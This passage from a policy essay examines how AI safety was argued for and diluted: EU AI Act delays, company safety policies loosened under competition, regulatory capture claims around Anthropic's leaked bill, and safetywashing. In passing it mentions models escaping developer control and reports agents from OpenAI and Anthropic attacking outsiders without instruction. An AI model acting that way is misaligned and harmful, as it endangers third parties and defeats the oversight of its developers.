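If trustworthy AI gave European companies an advantage, postponing the rules would also postpone that advantage. But the Commission now treated the rules mainly as a burden, so an official who had supported the Act only to help Europe compete had no reason left to object to the delay.

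The Commission did have a practical excuse for the delay. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and a rule that nobody knows how to follow is unlikely to build trust. Even someone who cared only about preventing harm could accept a delay for that reason. The rules were also postponed rather than repealed.

The proposal did not postpone the main duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. These duties require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks, including loss of control. The delayed rules deal mostly with reliability and discrimination. So the proposal affected the part of the law closest to AI safety less than the part closest to the original promise about trust.

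### Companies that watch their rivals

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit they had set. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, and each has since published a safety policy that depends in some way on what other companies do.

Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 policy that its adoption of certain safeguards may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

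Anthropic changed its position in stages. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. By October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if an ordinary competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding only a little to the risk. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, citing its rivals' speed.

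The argument about adding only a little risk is reasonable for some dangers. If one company releases a model that will help anybody make a weapon, attackers can use that model when a second company turns them away. The second company's safeguards then prevent less harm than they used to.

But the argument fails for loss of control, where every unsafe model is a separate source of danger. Suppose two companies each build a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, so the second company has roughly doubled the risk, even if the first was reckless.

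These policies matter to the prediction because the companies mostly justified them by catastrophic risk, as critics of the instrumental pitch recommend, rather than by innovation. The companies still weakened their commitments when keeping them threatened their competitive position. Anthropic had said more about danger than the other two, and it too gave up its promise to stop unilaterally.

### Would the outcome have been the same anyway?

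A change of government explains much of what happened in the United States. Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI policy and would probably have remade Biden's safety institute however Raimondo had argued for it. A change of government explains less in Britain, where Labour renamed the institute the Conservatives had founded but kept its work going and later increased its budget. It explains even less in the EU, where Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act and when it proposed delaying the Act, although the European Parliament had moved to the right in between.

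Lobbying fits the European case better. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to suspend parts of the Act for two years. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also note industry warnings that compliance costs would drive AI development to places with fewer rules. But companies do not always lobby against safety bodies. MacKenzie lists industry groups among the supporters of the American institute's mission. Many companies seem happy to have a government laboratory test their models if it cannot give them orders.

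The hardest explanation to rule out is that competition would have prevailed whatever advocates had said. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), Pérez-Urbina examined 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. In these texts, excessive trust in technology to solve social problems became more common after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although the executives also became more divided. The sample is small, and Pérez-Urbina devised the scoring. Still, ChatGPT came out a year before the Bletchley summit, so the commercial rush was under way before most governments had heard any argument for AI safety.

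Events can also increase funding for safety. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026) connects Britain's extra spending with the security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that summer. Ministers still described the money as an investment in growth, but they had described the institute that way before the incidents too, so the incidents are a more likely reason for the increase than the wording.

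Whether a safety measure survived seems to have depended more on how much it would burden companies than on how anyone had argued for it. Government testing placed little burden on companies, and it survived in both Britain and the United States under new names. Anthropic could have lost its competitive position by keeping its promise to pause alone, and it withdrew the promise even though it had always justified it by pointing to danger. The EU's duties on general-purpose models are a partial exception because they are binding and the Commission left them in place, but a developer can usually meet them without holding back a model.

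## Is talk of AI danger itself a way of selling AI?

Some advocates use profit to sell safety. Critics of the AI companies often suspect the reverse, that the companies use safety to sell AI. They make three separate charges:

- Advertising: a company that warns about its AI is really boasting about how powerful it is.
- Regulatory capture: large companies want safety rules because the rules will protect them from rivals.
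- Safetywashing: companies define safety so that their own products pass.

A company could be guilty of one and innocent of the others.

### Danger as advertising

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to produce fake news and spam. The decision made headlines around the world. OpenAI released the full model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics have cited the episode ever since as an example of warnings that serve as publicity. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the hype about a technology and builds on it.

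Warnings about AI still also serve as publicity. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the same day that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. An investor could take both announcements as signs of an extraordinary product. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and Karpf notes that it was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

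But an announcement can be good publicity and also be true, and outsiders could check the encryption claim. Experts pointed out that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, yet the discovery alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

Warnings can also hurt AI companies. Fortune found that corporate buyers took Amodei's warnings as a sign of diligence, but politicians have been less impressed. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that the leaders of AI companies were becoming "a monumental political liability". Some critics of AI safety also reject the theory that the warnings are advertising. Matthew Petti, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in September 2026, considered the people giving the warnings mistaken but sincere, with "an almost religious belief" that superintelligence would soon supplant humanity.

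### Rules that keep rivals out

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the firms that lawmakers meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this usually happens, because an industry has enough at stake in its own rules to lobby hard over them, while each member of the public has too little at stake to pay attention.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, made this charge against Amodei's proposals of November 2026. Amodei wanted a federal law to require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company and a controlled pace of development. He also wanted a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors without human involvement.

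Sacks replied that big companies with a single family of models could absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Fixed costs do favour large firms. If complying cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its latest quarterly rate, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million.

The start-up would pay this only if the law covered it, which would depend on how lawmakers defined the "frontier" AI Amodei was writing about. In October, Sacks had attacked an earlier Anthropic draft that set the threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations, which he said would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point, because any fixed threshold would cover more companies as computing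 got cheaper. If training at that scale cost $30 million today and computing became 30% cheaper every year, it would cost about $5 million in five years. Lawmakers could raise the threshold as costs fall, but some safety advocates would object because they also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter.

Other parts of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as self-protection. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have obeyed every AI rule. A company seeking protection would normally want compliance to shield it from lawsuits. The company that gains most from using AI in its own research would also lose most from the speed limit, and Anthropic is a strong candidate.

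On the other hand, slowing everyone down could keep the leading company ahead. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls, which make it harder for Chinese rivals to get advanced chips. Keeping them helps Anthropic, though he may sincerely believe it also makes the world safer.

Regulatory capture can happen even when the people calling for regulation are sincere. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competition. Petti's objection to AI safety is similar. He argues that sincere fear is leading people to put AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly", and that a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of the knowledge and technology it needs to defend itself. If he is right about the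 effect, his objection holds even though many supporters of such rules have nothing to sell.

His argument is much stronger against a ban on independent research than against a law that requires the largest companies to submit to testing. Some supporters of regulation share part of his worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying no rules were needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

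### Where the companies put their money

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. If large AI companies wanted safety rules as a barrier to competition, we would expect them to have supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

This is good evidence that most of the big companies didn't want that law. It is weaker evidence against regulatory capture in general, because the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A company could oppose rules that burden only the leaders but welcome ones that also burden smaller competitors.

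Campaign money has gone to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In August 2025 investors and technology executives, including Brockman, launched a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards. Nine months later Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits. He may have changed his mind as AI advanced, or may see no conflict between the two positions. Either way, the industry has not followed a single plan to obtain strict rules.

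### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company that wanted tough rules to drive out its competitors is very unlikely to have written this bill.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaked bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have had to prove its case in federal court. Evaluators could have taken money from the companies they checked, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

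The fullest criticism came from Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. He compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties had introduced in July, and found Anthropic's version much weaker:

- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
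- The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that nothing told the court to consider the harm of letting the model go ahead.
- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, and the Commerce Department could never set its own standard for what counts as safe.

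Hashim also said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

Sacks and the safety advocates accused Anthropic of nearly opposite things. Sacks thought the bill would burden start-ups, while the advocates thought it would protect Anthropic from the government. Both could be right, since a law can impose paperwork on small companies and barely restrain large ones. The advocates were also describing regulatory capture, because a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws serves the companies it is supposed to control.

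Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company ultimately wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that any federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic may have held this view all along, or it may have changed its position under pressure from critics.

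### Who decides what counts as safe

"Safetywashing" is modelled on "greenwashing", as when a hotel asks guests to reuse their towels to help the planet and saves money on laundry. Safetywashing is harder to prove. Researchers can measure a company's carbon emissions, but they have no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe, and some of the tests they use mostly measure capability. Someone who accuses a company of safetywashing may therefore just disagree with its approach to safety.

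De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use the word "safety" in 75 documents from their websites up to July 2025. They sorted the passages by theme and looked for patterns in the language. The companies described safety as a responsibility they share with users, governments and civil society, but seldom made clear who would answer for actual harm. They also welcomed regulation on certain conditions. Anthropic wanted it to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law.

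This shows that the companies prefer a kind of safety that leaves them in charge, but not that their products are less safe than they claim, because the researchers studied only the companies' language. Their method also makes it hard for a company to be judged favorably. When Google wrote that leaving some decisions to companies "would be undemocratic", De and colleagues interpreted even this as a way for Google to reinforce its authority over everything else.

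In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering but dropped its standards. In older industries, society first decides how much risk it will accept. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system meets that limit in a particular use. For example, under the strictest of four common safety levels, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

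AI companies have instead written safety cases for general claims, such as that a model will not try to undermine their safety measures, with no numerical limit and no particular use in mind. Without a stated limit, a company does not have to say how low a failure rate it has shown, and the amount of testing needed depends heavily on that rate. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. After 300 such trials, she can claim only that it fails less than about once in 100.

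Khlaaf and Myers West focus mainly on military systems, where these objections are especially serious. They are less convincing when they dismiss worries about what AI systems might do on their own as speculative. A year later, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outsiders without being told to. Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism also does not support less regulation, since they ask for stricter standards than the companies use.

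### What a motive can and cannot show

A locksmith who says your lock is weak may be right, even though he would like to sell you a new one. A motive is a reason to give someone's word less weight, but it has no bearing on evidence that other people can check.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise:

new odds of danger = old odds × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

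Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger is real, its warning is not evidence of danger or of safety. The listener should therefore stay at 10%, and even complete cynicism about the company is no reason to go lower. If an academic with no product is three times as likely to give the warning when the danger is real as when it is not, the academic's warning should move the listener's odds to 3 to 9, or 25%.

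Many people with no AI product to sell give these warnings. In 1951, long before chatbots were sold, Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Bengio has gone further than most company leaders, and in October 2026 he advised people who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. Academics have interests too, such as grants and attention, but these don't depend on the success of Anthropic or OpenAI.

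A better test of the companies' sincerity is whether they do things that would make little sense if they didn't believe their own warnings. According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, Sacks proposed such a test in September when he told Amodei to slow down and stop pretending he needed anyone's permission. Anthropic has since postponed some releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. These delays probably set it back, though outsiders can't tell how much, and it is still racing. But a company that sincerely feared AI might also keep racing if it believed that stopping alone would achieve little, as the racing models suggest.

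Private statements also help show whether the warnings are marketing. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Staff would have no marketing reason to say this to one another. The leaked bill counts against Anthropic by the same standard, because the company was privately proposing weaker rules than its public warnings seemed to call for.

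### How the charge sounds to an investor

Advocates who say that safety is profitable make this suspicion worse. When Amodei hires someone who chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is a clever way to spread good habits, but investors also learn from it that Anthropic gains staff, and sometimes customers, by appearing careful.

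The more profitable safety sounds, the more warnings an investor will expect to hear even if there is no danger, so the fraction in the formula moves towards 1. Someone who hears that AI safety is a growing market, and then that AI might escape human control, may reasonably treat the warning as an advertisement. Ralston and Rosenblatt are especially open to this suspicion, because Ralston invests in safety companies and Rosenblatt runs a firm that does alignment research.

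Such a speaker can point to evidence from people who don't profit, such as AISI's account of its agents attacking strangers. She can also support something that would cost her money. The investor learns very little about her beliefs if she sells safety audits and wants a law making them compulsory. He learns more if she also wants the law to forbid auditors from taking money directly from the companies they check, who are her customers.
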